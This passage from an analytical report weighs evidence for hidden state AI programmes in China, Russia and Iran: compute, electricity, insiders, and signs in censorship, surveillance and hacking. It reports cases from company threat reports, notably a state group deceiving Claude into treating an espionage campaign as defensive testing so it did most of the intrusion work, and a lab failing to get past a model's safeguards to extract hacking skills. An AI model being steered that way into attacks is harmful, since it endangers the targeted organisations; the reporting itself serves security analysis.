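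None of this shows who is using the machines. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site with 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger has, and says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. If the state took control of half the site, the images would probably look the same.

### The electricity for half a million chips

An H100 uses 700 watts by itself, but it also needs processors, network switches and power supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 at about 150 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each. A figure of 1.4 kilowatts is therefore reasonable, and gives

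500,000 × 1.4 kW = 700 MW

That is seven sites of 100 MW. Cooling and other equipment usually add 20 to 50 per cent, for a total of 840 to 1,050 MW at full load. The 500 MW given earlier for the hidden project that the AI Futures Project describes assumes a round one kilowatt per chip, and is probably too low for H100s.

The power needed for a given amount of computing depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *data centers* page lists 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, or about 845 W per H100e. The same calculation can be done for Horinger.

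| Chips | IT power per H100e | IT power for 500,000 H100e | Number of 100 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 700 MW | 7 |
| Newer Nvidia chips, as at Colossus 2 | 0.84 kW | 420 MW | 4 to 5 |
| Huawei Ascend chips, as at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 1,050 MW | 10 to 11 |

A state that used Huawei's chips to avoid foreign sellers would leave fewer purchase records, but it would need about two and a half times as much electricity as with Nvidia's newer chips. A state running a secret programme would therefore find it hard to minimise both kinds of evidence.

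Efficiency is also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a trend of about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. At that rate, compute that takes 700 MW now would take about 170 MW in three years. Chinese chips may not follow the trend. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger in early 2028, after Huawei adds newer chips, works out to 2.5 kilowatts per H100e, which is less efficient than today.

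National electricity statistics would not reveal a programme of this size. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says 30 gigawatts is about 2.5 per cent of China's average generation, so one gigawatt would be less than 0.1 per cent. The local effects would be much easier to see, because a gigawatt, about as much as Seattle uses, needs its own high-voltage lines or a power station nearby.

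### Can several sites train one model?

A state could avoid building one enormous site if it could train a single model across several smaller ones. Communication makes this difficult, because each group of chips works on different data and the groups must then combine their results before continuing. *Agora* (2026) explains that chips within one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while servers in the same data centre exchange tens.

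Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each site has to send two bytes for every parameter after each training step. Sending those two terabytes would take 40 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes a second. If the step itself takes only a few seconds, the chips will be idle most of the time. Researchers have found ways to combine results less often. Doing so every 100 steps would cut the average delay to 0.4 seconds a step, although the model might learn less from each step.

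By 2024, Google had trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres, using its own fast network. Pooling machines from many owners is much harder. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, published in October 2026, describes the networks between distant sites as slow and unreliable, and says progress still comes almost entirely from a few companies with vast centralised facilities. In *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, published in August 2026, Shah and Blier proposed narrowing the gap with special network hardware, and illustrated the idea on a model of a network linking nine cities.

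In late 2025, Epoch AI expected most companies to keep training at single sites for the next two years, because the sites were growing fast enough. Companies do what is convenient for them, but a state hiding its work might accept more inconvenience. It could also lay its own fibre, so its position would be closer to Google's than to that of universities sharing spare machines. Seven linked sites of 100 MW each therefore look feasible in 2026, but each would still be ten times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect.

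*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a more extreme split, with 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites. It suggests that a state would willingly pay, say, 30 per cent more to spread them out this way. Half a million chips would need 100 such sites, at about 7 MW each. Every site would need regular repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 500,000 would have one about every six minutes. Many would need a technician to replace a part or reseat a cable.

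Repairs are also the main reason Teague and colleagues think a state is unlikely to hide a large training cluster under the sea. China already has small commercial data centres on the seabed, and power and cooling would be manageable. But a cable inside a sealed capsule is hard to replace, and the ships and shipyards needed to install the capsules are easy to watch. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

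### Beijing Military City

The most specific public suspicion concerns the military complex under construction south-west of Beijing. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that it covers 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and that experts expect it to replace the PLA's command centre in the Western Hills.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits the China-Russia Report newsletter, thinks Beijing Military City could also contain a secret campus for building AGI. He points out in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a command centre gives the state a reason for heavy security and underground construction. The site has room for a very large data centre and for expansion. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster adds that a single campus is better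 for training than scattered sites, because communication between sites adds delays.

Webster also writes that there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a state committed to such a programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it means the lack of evidence hardly counts against his theory, and the same reasoning misled American analysts over Iraq.

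His positive evidence is weak too. A command centre would have the same fences, guards and tunnels whether or not it contained an AI campus, so they are little evidence of one. The size of the site is less unusual than he suggests. He compares it with 92 acres for a planned Meta campus, but OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres. The argument about delays is also weaker now that large companies have trained models across several sites.

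Outsiders can still test the theory, because a large AI campus would need far more power and equipment than a command centre. The table compares what they might see in each case, assuming the campus has 500,000 H100s. The figures for a command centre are guesses.

| Evidence | Command centre only | Command centre with an AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines and substations | Probably tens of megawatts | 840 to 1,050 MW more |
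| Cooling | Enough for offices, bunkers and ordinary servers | At least 23 more towers like those in Omaha, or another outlet for the same heat |
| Deliveries | Mostly furniture, vehicles and communications equipment | More than 60,000 servers with eight chips each |
| Staff | Officers, guards and signals specialists | Also AI researchers, and technicians to replace failed parts all day |

The power supply would be the best place to start, because analysts can watch substations and transmission lines being built even if the halls are underground. Baker and colleagues add that the suppliers of a data centre's other specialised parts may have useful records. If the complex opens with a power supply far below a gigawatt, analysts could confidently rule out a campus of this size. They could not rule out a few thousand chips, which a modern command centre might well use anyway to run models for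 its staff. Even if they found a gigawatt of computers, they would need documents or an insider to learn whether the machines were training a new model or running an existing one.

### Following the chips instead

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. MIRI is an American group that worries about superintelligence and wants governments to be able to halt its development.

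Their main reason is that a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Such a site uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. The world already had roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW, any of which might have room for that many chips. They also argue that inspectors who searched every medium-sized data centre would waste most of their time, since AI used less than 20 per cent of data centre electricity in 2024. States might also refuse to open buildings that run classified networks. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

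Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking what happens as a dangerous programme needs less compute. They find that, of the possible controls, searching for hidden sites fails first. Tracking new chips should work for longer, since a chip is just as traceable in a small cluster as in a big one.

But chip tracking needs the factory's cooperation, and nobody outside China can put inspectors in Huawei's factories. It also comes too late for the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that investigators have already lost track of. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching buildings as well as chips, even under the future agreement they write about. An analyst studying China today would probably learn more from buildings if a programme is large enough to need 100 MW sites, and more from chips if it is smaller.

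### The people who would know

A large programme needs builders, technicians and researchers. About 3,000 people were working on the Stargate site in Abilene in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes that a workforce that size, drawn from many organisations, is hard to vet. Builders can reveal that a site exists, but only the researchers, a much smaller group, would know its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also by Scher, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills.

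Recruitment might expose a programme before it achieves anything. Contractors advertise for electricians, and a remote site has to attract technicians from elsewhere. A state can approach researchers privately, but their former colleagues will notice them leave and wonder where they went.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even against scattered clusters, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Both can be right, because dividing a big programme among many sites doesn't reduce the number of researchers who could talk, whereas a small programme has few to begin with.

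How likely is it that somebody talks? Suppose 300 people know what a programme is for, and each has a one in 1,000 chance each year of telling a foreign government or journalist. The chance that at least one does so within three years is

1 − 0.999^900 ≈ 59 per cent

If each person's chance is one in 10,000, the result is only 9 per cent. Soviet experience suggests the rate could be lower still in a closed state. Biopreparat's 30,000 staff produced one decisive leak in about 15 years, or at most 450,000 person-years. At that rate, 300 people would have a 0.2 per cent chance of producing one in three years. But most Biopreparat staff probably did not know its real purpose. If only a tenth did, the figure rises to 2 per cent.

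Chinese AI researchers have much more contact with the outside world than Soviet biologists had, and information about their work gets out. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder talked in detail about the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains models and how Huawei's systems compare with Nvidia's, details no satellite could have provided. But DeepSeek is a private company, and anyone who leaked from a military project would risk a far worse punishment.

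*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, five are for checking what known chips are doing, and three aim to stop dangerous methods and models from spreading. The other eight, in the table below, are for finding or deterring covert projects. The last column is about whether outsiders could use them on China now.

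| Method | Precedent or problem | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | An American financial regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Yes, especially with an offer of asylum |
| Spying on known targets | Arms control treaties explicitly allow some of it | Yes |
| Searching for unknown projects | AI research has a smaller physical footprint than weapons programmes | Yes |
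| Interviews with researchers and officials | Chemical weapons inspectors may interview a site's staff | Only with people outside China |
| International search warrants | States may demand short-notice chemical weapons inspections, but none ever has | No |
| Leaders condemning secret projects | In 1973 the CIA's director ordered staff to report improper activities | Only if Beijing chose to |
| Lie detectors | Scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening | Only with people outside China |
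| Sting operations | Police use them against drug dealers and terrorists | Perhaps, outside China |

According to the paper, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective methods against covert projects, although its rankings are informal judgements. Governments can use both today without China's consent.

Human sources are most valuable for detecting work that buildings do little to reveal. The paper cites an analysis of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them using less compute than eight H100s provide. The paper identifies no way to reliably find every cluster that small, so an early breakthrough would probably come to light only if someone disclosed it.

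This advantage may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work. According to the paper, most AI research still needs both human experts and compute, but once models are good enough at it, a project will need only the compute. A secret laboratory could then replace most of its 300 insiders with copies of a model, which cannot defect, though it would need more chips and electricity to run them.

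## What censorship, surveillance and hacking reveal about hidden capability

A state that hid its chips, buildings and staff would presumably still want to use the model it had built. The Chinese government cares a great deal about controlling information. If it had a model much better than the public ones, the argument goes, it would soon use it for censorship, surveillance, propaganda or hacking, and outsiders would notice the improvement. The activity outsiders can see looks ordinary, so there is probably no such model.

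Looking for a secret model's effects on censorship, surveillance and hacking works only if the state is likely to use the model for them, the model is likely to make a visible difference, and outsiders are likely to recognise the cause. If each has an illustrative 50 per cent chance, outsiders would identify an existing model only 12.5 per cent of the time, and finding nothing would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that one exists from 10 per cent to about 9. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the estimate would fall to about 3 per cent.

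A deployed tool also shows only the minimum a state can do. If a police force uses a mediocre model, the state has at least that model, but it could also have a better one.

### Why censors prefer cheap models

Chinese platforms do most of the censoring themselves, on orders from regulators, and must check an enormous number of posts. Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day of 200 tokens (word fragments) each. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a small model with a billion parameters would need about 12 H100e to keep up. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 12,000, more than twice as many as it took to train Qwen3-Max in 90 days. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing power they need, but they would still need far more than the small model.

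A platform could let the small model check everything and send the most doubtful 1 per cent to the large one. That would take about 130 H100e. A censor could therefore use an excellent model on the hardest cases, but users would see only a slight change, because the small model would still handle the other 99 per cent.

Much of the control also happens before anyone posts anything. In an article summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Colville argues that Chinese regulations have made DeepSeek's model an ideal tool for "public opinion guidance", the Party's term for aligning the public with state policy. A chatbot can give approved answers without being more capable than foreign models.

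### What police purchases and leaks show

The best statistical evidence on Chinese surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, with Andrew Kao. They compared almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. The purchases seem to have curbed protests, because good weather, which usually brings more protests, had a smaller effect in places that had bought more of the technology. Companies that won a facial recognition contract also produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years afterwards than in the two years before.

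This supports the first step of the argument, since Chinese officials put AI to work quickly when they feared unrest. But they bought it from ordinary companies through public contracts, and the data end before large language models arrived. The study shows how local police obtain commercial technology, which may be very different from how Beijing would share secret technology.

Leaks give a more recent view. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a database left unsecured on a Baidu server. It held 133,000 examples of text for a language model to check for sensitive content, with entries as late as December 2024. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, and an old idiom about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which can hint at a leader losing power. A keyword filter would miss that hint, but a fairly ordinary language model could catch it. The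 database did not identify the model or show how well it worked.

Some censorship has become cruder. *A Wall Behind a Wall* (2025) measured a separate internet filter in Henan province. The filter was less sophisticated than the national firewall and people could bypass it with simple methods, yet at times it blocked ten times as many websites because it blocked whole groups of addresses at once. Building it would not require a frontier model. The case also shows that a province may use a worse tool than the central government has, so a poor provincial system is weak evidence of what Beijing has.

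Researchers could look for a sudden improvement in censorship by posting the same disguised phrases on several platforms every month and timing their removal. Even a large improvement would be hard to interpret in 2026, because any platform can download an open-weight model that understands allusions.

### Analysts who use Claude

The most detailed evidence on surveillance now comes from American AI companies, which can see what their users type. IT Brew (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had found people linked to Chinese government entities asking ChatGPT to help monitor social media on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is much more extensive and covers accounts that the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026.

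Anthropic believes one group of accounts belonged to a municipal cyber police unit. The unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau instructed Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving China's national security apparatus.

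Another operation collected information on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christians. According to Anthropic, this work had once taken many teams of analysts, but a single office now used Claude, a commercial American model, to produce thousands of investigations a month. Someone who saw only the smaller staff and larger output might have wrongly suspected a secret model.

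Other uses were modest. An operation that Anthropic attributes, with medium confidence, to a government contractor processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, which a few people could read without AI.

### Propaganda that hardly anyone saw

Propaganda should be a good test because it is meant to reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited reports on what they called "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its help.

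The campaign did badly. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations and that teams there had tried running two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the teams probably had no access to anything much better, since the work still needed 300 people and they were trying out published models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, likely Chinese, whose staff similarly used ChatGPT to write posts, automate logins and polish their work reports.

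In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* likewise reported that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough capability. But investigators mostly find operations that make mistakes. If a secret model wrote as thousands of convincing people who never repeated themselves, the campaign might never appear in a threat report. The poor campaigns they have found show the capability ordinary Chinese operators have, but are only weak evidence that no better campaign exists.

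### Hacking with commercial models

The best-known case of Chinese state hacking with AI dates from mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Fortune (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, and that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution. According to a client summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the hackers deceived Claude into treating the work as defensive tests for a security company. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself. That percentage shows how much labour the hackers saved, but not how difficult the work was.

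Other state hackers use Chinese models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported in August that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malicious software. So AI has visibly changed Chinese hacking, but a public model seems to explain the change.

The attacks that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, by hackers from several countries, were much faster and cheaper than earlier ones. None depended on a technique new to defenders, which fits the view that states have no secret model far ahead of the rest. But these attacks were all carried out with Claude, and a group with a better model would have had little reason to use it.

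Google's findings have a similar limit, though they also draw on its investigations of break-ins. Its report on late 2025 found no state hackers with capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May 2026 Google described the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw, and they were criminals rather than state hackers. These conclusions may already be out of date, since the November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

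Skilled hacking is also becoming weaker evidence of who is responsible. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They had Claude search network equipment software around the clock, and in one month it found more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the manufacturers. A few years ago, an analyst might reasonably have taken this for the work of a well-funded state laboratory. If China had a secret model and used it to attack many targets at once, investigators might now blame criminals or students using a commercial model.

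### Does using Claude mean having nothing better?

The table lists the main Chinese cases in which a company or news outlet has identified the model.

| User | Model | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hacking group GTG-1002 | Claude | Attacks on about 30 organisations | Anthropic |
| Municipal cyber police unit | Claude | Daily reports on politically sensitive incidents | Anthropic |
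| Probable contractor for state security | Claude | Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Anthropic |
| Military researcher | Claude and an unidentified local model | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Anthropic |
| Person linked to law enforcement | ChatGPT; colleagues reportedly tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Planning and reporting on influence operations | OpenAI |
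| Hacking group APT27 | Gemini | Software to manage a network that hides where attacks come from | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| State-affiliated hacking groups | DeepSeek | Routine tasks and malicious software | Bloomberg |

Chinese use of Claude for surveillance and hacking might suggest that China has nothing better. China blocks many foreign websites, Anthropic bars Chinese users, and anyone who gets around both restrictions risks exposing secrets to an American company. A state hacker with a better model at home would seem to have little reason to take that risk. The users in Anthropic's surveillance and hacking cases did not even have the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead.

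**They may have had no access to a secret model.** Beijing would be unlikely to give one to a city's cyber police, just as Britain's wartime government did not let police stations read decoded German messages. Such a unit would use Claude about as often whether or not a secret model existed, so its use of Claude should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is one. An elite hacking group would be more likely to have access. Suppose the chance of it using Claude was 60 per cent if China had no secret model and 30 per cent if it had one. Seeing the group use Claude would then lower an analyst's estimate that the model exists from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. GTG-1002's use of Claude is therefore better evidence than all the police cases together, although outsiders do not know how senior the group is.

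Convenience is another good explanation. Claude comes with tools for writing and running code, and a secret model might have no comparable software around it. Users can also combine models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that malicious users were increasingly doing so. The military researcher in the table, whom Anthropic links to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, connected their software to a model on an internal network. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic could see the work done with Claude but does not identify the other model. It was probably an ordinary open-weight model, but someone using a secret model for the sensitive parts would work the same way.

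The argument from deniability is weaker. Using Claude hides the existence of a Chinese model, since investigators who recover the attack code find an American model's work. But it exposes the operation to Anthropic, which could read GTG-1002's instructions and named China as the sponsor. A group that wanted to stay anonymous would do better to run a downloaded model on its own machines. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that China-linked groups run AI on the computers of companies they have broken into. This gives them free computing power and leaves fewer outsiders able to watch.

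According to Anthropic, some of these users had not chosen an American model, because DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One person, probably affiliated with the PLA, thought that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing camera footage from Chengdu to judge whether someone under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a police case management system thought they were using DeepSeek. The forwarding also casts some doubt on reports that hackers use DeepSeek, because a hacker who reached it online through a programming tool may have received Claude's answers, although one who had downloaded DeepSeek's model would not have.

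### What the laboratories' own behaviour suggests

The companies reveal more about hidden capability than their customers do. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories used its models for unauthorised distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems it uses to develop its own models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

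Neither Anthropic nor the committee is a neutral judge, but if the numbers are even roughly right, Alibaba is unlikely to have had a much better model of its own in mid-2026. Learning from that model would have been cheaper and safer than running thousands of fake accounts.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to a rival American company's best model. A company with a secret model as good at hacking as Mythos would have had little need to do this, so ChinaTalk's story about a withheld Zhipu model was probably still fiction that summer.

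This evidence doesn't rule out a separate state laboratory that shares nothing with the companies, although such a laboratory would have to get ahead of them without most of their engineers. It also shows only what the companies lacked at the time, and a company that copies a stronger model in July may have a stronger model of its own by December.

### Reasons to hold the best model back

Governments have good reasons to keep a powerful capability from most of their own officials. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that the German armed forces had encrypted with the Enigma machine. If Germany had found out, it could have changed its ciphers. When the British learned of a supply convoy from decoded messages, they often flew an aircraft over it before attacking, so that its crews would think the aircraft had found them. German investigators repeatedly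 looked into their losses and decided that Enigma was secure. The British government kept the secret until the 1970s.

But the British used the capability throughout the war and disguised the results. Germany saw the sunken ships and blamed spies, aircraft and radar. A secret model could likewise have large effects that outsiders notice but explain in some other way. This is a more serious problem for the downstream argument than a model that is never used, because a state can gain most of the benefit while hiding the cause.

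How much a state loses by revealing a model depends on the task. Each use of an unknown software flaw gives defenders a chance to find and repair it, so a hacking agency has a strong reason to save its best flaws for a war. Censorship reveals much less. Citizens may complain if posts disappear faster, but they cannot repair anything. Beijing could use a secret model to find dissidents at home without warning foreign governments, as long as few people knew where the names came from. The main drawbacks would be the use of scarce chips and the risk that someone in a police station reveals the secret.

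Saving software flaws for later also gets harder as everyone's models improve. Suppose China has a secret stock of 100 flaws. If other people find and repair 10 per cent each year, 73 remain after three years. If better public models help them find and repair half each year, only 12 or 13 remain. Chinese hackers would then have to use the flaws soon, before they were repaired, and a sudden series of successful attacks on well-defended targets would become more likely. The same models would also help foreign defenders investigate the attacks, although the defenders would still have to work out whether the attackers had used a secret Chinese model or a commercial one.

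## Russia, Iran and programmes built on other countries' models

Neither Russia nor Iran has enough chips to train a frontier model. Both already use AI in warfare and domestic surveillance, but they depend heavily on foreign models, chips and software. Any secret programme in either country would probably be far smaller than the Chinese programmes discussed so far.

### What Russia has

Russia plans to expand its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, about what 1,000 H100s achieve in AI training. But supercomputer rankings count more precise operations, which an H100 performs about 15 times more slowly, so matching the target on that measure would take about 15,000 H100s. Russia's target probably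 uses the ranking measure, because its machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2022 added up to almost exactly 0.073 exaflops.

| Cluster or country | H100e |
|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 |
| VNET's site at Bayin Ulanqab, China | 123,000 |
| ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia | about 80,000 |
| Russia's national target for 2030 | about 15,000 |
| Russia's starting point | about 1,100 |

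The first two figures are from Epoch AI. The third is converted from the 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips that ByteDance was reportedly deploying through a cloud company, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

Russia's 2030 target for the whole country is 15,000 H100e, about 1 per cent of the capacity of one American cluster and an eighth of that of one Chinese cluster. Even if Russia used all of it, training Grok 4, a model from 2025, would take more than two and a half years. The official figures may leave out chips that companies have bought on the grey market, but Russia would need more than ten times its 2030 target to train Grok 4 in 90 days.

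The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* goes further, saying that Russian companies can fine-tune existing models (train them a little more on new examples) but cannot train large ones from scratch. That is probably too strong, because with 1,100 H100e in one place, Russia could have trained a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about three and a half months.

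Russia has enough electricity but too few chips. Its data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid capacity in April 2024, while 15,000 H100s need only about 21 megawatts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Russian-designed processors after Russia invaded Ukraine, and more than 300,000 of them were stranded in Taiwan. The Russia Program adds that Chinese factories won't make them either, because they fear American sanctions.

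In May 2026 German Gref, the head of state-owned Sberbank, said he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips, Reuters reported. www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 processors in 2026 and that ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. Sberbank is likely to wait a long time behind ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

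President Putin has said that only three countries, including Russia, can develop homegrown AI models, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Firstpost's *Russia’s uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions* argues that sanctions have failed to marginalise Russia, citing Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow. But a company's own conference is weak evidence of where its models came from. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its models on Alibaba's Qwen and says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90 per cent of the cost. Some models from Sberbank and the search company Yandex are reportedly built on Chinese models too, according to the Russia Program. Trivium China's *Russia wants Chinese GPUs* (2026) calls Sberbank's GigaChat a "lagging" alternative to ChatGPT. A member of the Russian industry quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it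 trailing global leaders* attributes Russia's lag to a late start, less compute and less training data.

Many of the people who might have helped Russia catch up in AI have left. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, gives the example of Nebius, which Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands and which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. These emigrants could help foreign analysts because they know who stayed.

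Research papers would help less. Fortune (2022) cites fewer than 50 peer-reviewed Russian AI papers in 2019, against more than 1,500 from China. The Russian government wants 450 leading conference papers and 450 journal papers a year by 2030. Until Russian researchers publish much more often, an author who goes a year without a paper will look normal.

### Russian drones and hackers

Russia has nevertheless produced one of the five dangers without a frontier model. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no parts that would let an operator control the drones. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, one that flies and picks targets by itself, and that it has caused civilian casualties. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian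 drones came from companies based in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics.

Russian hackers also appear to have used foreign models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which queried an open-weight Qwen model for commands to run on infected machines. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military hacking group.

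Russia keeps its military plans secret by the usual means. Its ten-year armament programme is classified, and a draft AI law published in March 2026 exempts defence and security. Outsiders still learned about the V2U drone because Russia cannot stop Ukraine from collecting the wreckage. CSIS also followed more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them semi-closed, where Russian engineers and volunteers discuss their drones.

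### What Iran has

Iran is weaker still, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of its compute. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said in 2025 that the government had bought the equipment for a national GPU farm (Iran Daily, *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*). Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian models were impressive but small, and that developers ended up relying on smuggled chips. If Iran had the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips, which is a guess, it would take 39 years to train Grok 4.

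In April 2026 an American-Israeli strike hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*. Iran had publicised the platform. After losing the data centre, it has good reason to hide the next one, as it hid its uranium plants at Natanz and Fordow for years, though the hidden cluster would still be small.

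The platform relies on open-source technology. Officials told Biometric Update that it would keep working under sanctions and without access to the outside internet. Iran's AI policy is mainly about security, according to Filterwatch (2025). Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025) argues that economic isolation and heavy state control are holding the country back.

Iran also struggles to keep its experts. According to the Hoover Institution, only half of its graduates have jobs, which gives many students a reason to consider leaving. Kiselev says that members of the elite seized many of the technology companies that Iranians had built in the 2010s.

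In March 2025 Iran International published a complaint that Iranian AI papers were declining. Sanctions are a simpler explanation for such a decline than a hidden programme. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) describes how companies that are overcautious about sanctions cut Iranian academics off from digital tools that an American licence permits.

### How Iran uses AI

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Iran used AI during the protests and war of early 2026. The threat intelligence company found that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and easier to scale, but did not create new ones. An analyst quoted by Cybersecurity Dive likewise said that AI had made it quicker to turn intent into action. Hackers used ChatGPT and Gemini to research targets, write deceptive messages and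 develop malicious code. In one program, investigators found emojis in text meant only for the programmers. People rarely put emojis in such text, but language models often do.

Iranian propaganda was much more successful than the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister. Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-generated memes got nearly a billion views in 50 days. Iran almost certainly did not have better models than China, but its jokes about an unpopular war appealed to many people. The reach of propaganda is therefore a poor measure of the AI behind it.

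Iran has used the Russian facial recognition system FindFace for surveillance since 2019. The system can map a person's contacts from the people they meet on camera. Journalists at Forbidden Stories learned of this from leaked corporate records. They did not prove that police used the system against protesters in January 2026, although Recorded Future thinks the police very likely did. An 88-day internet blackout that began that month hid much of what the police did.

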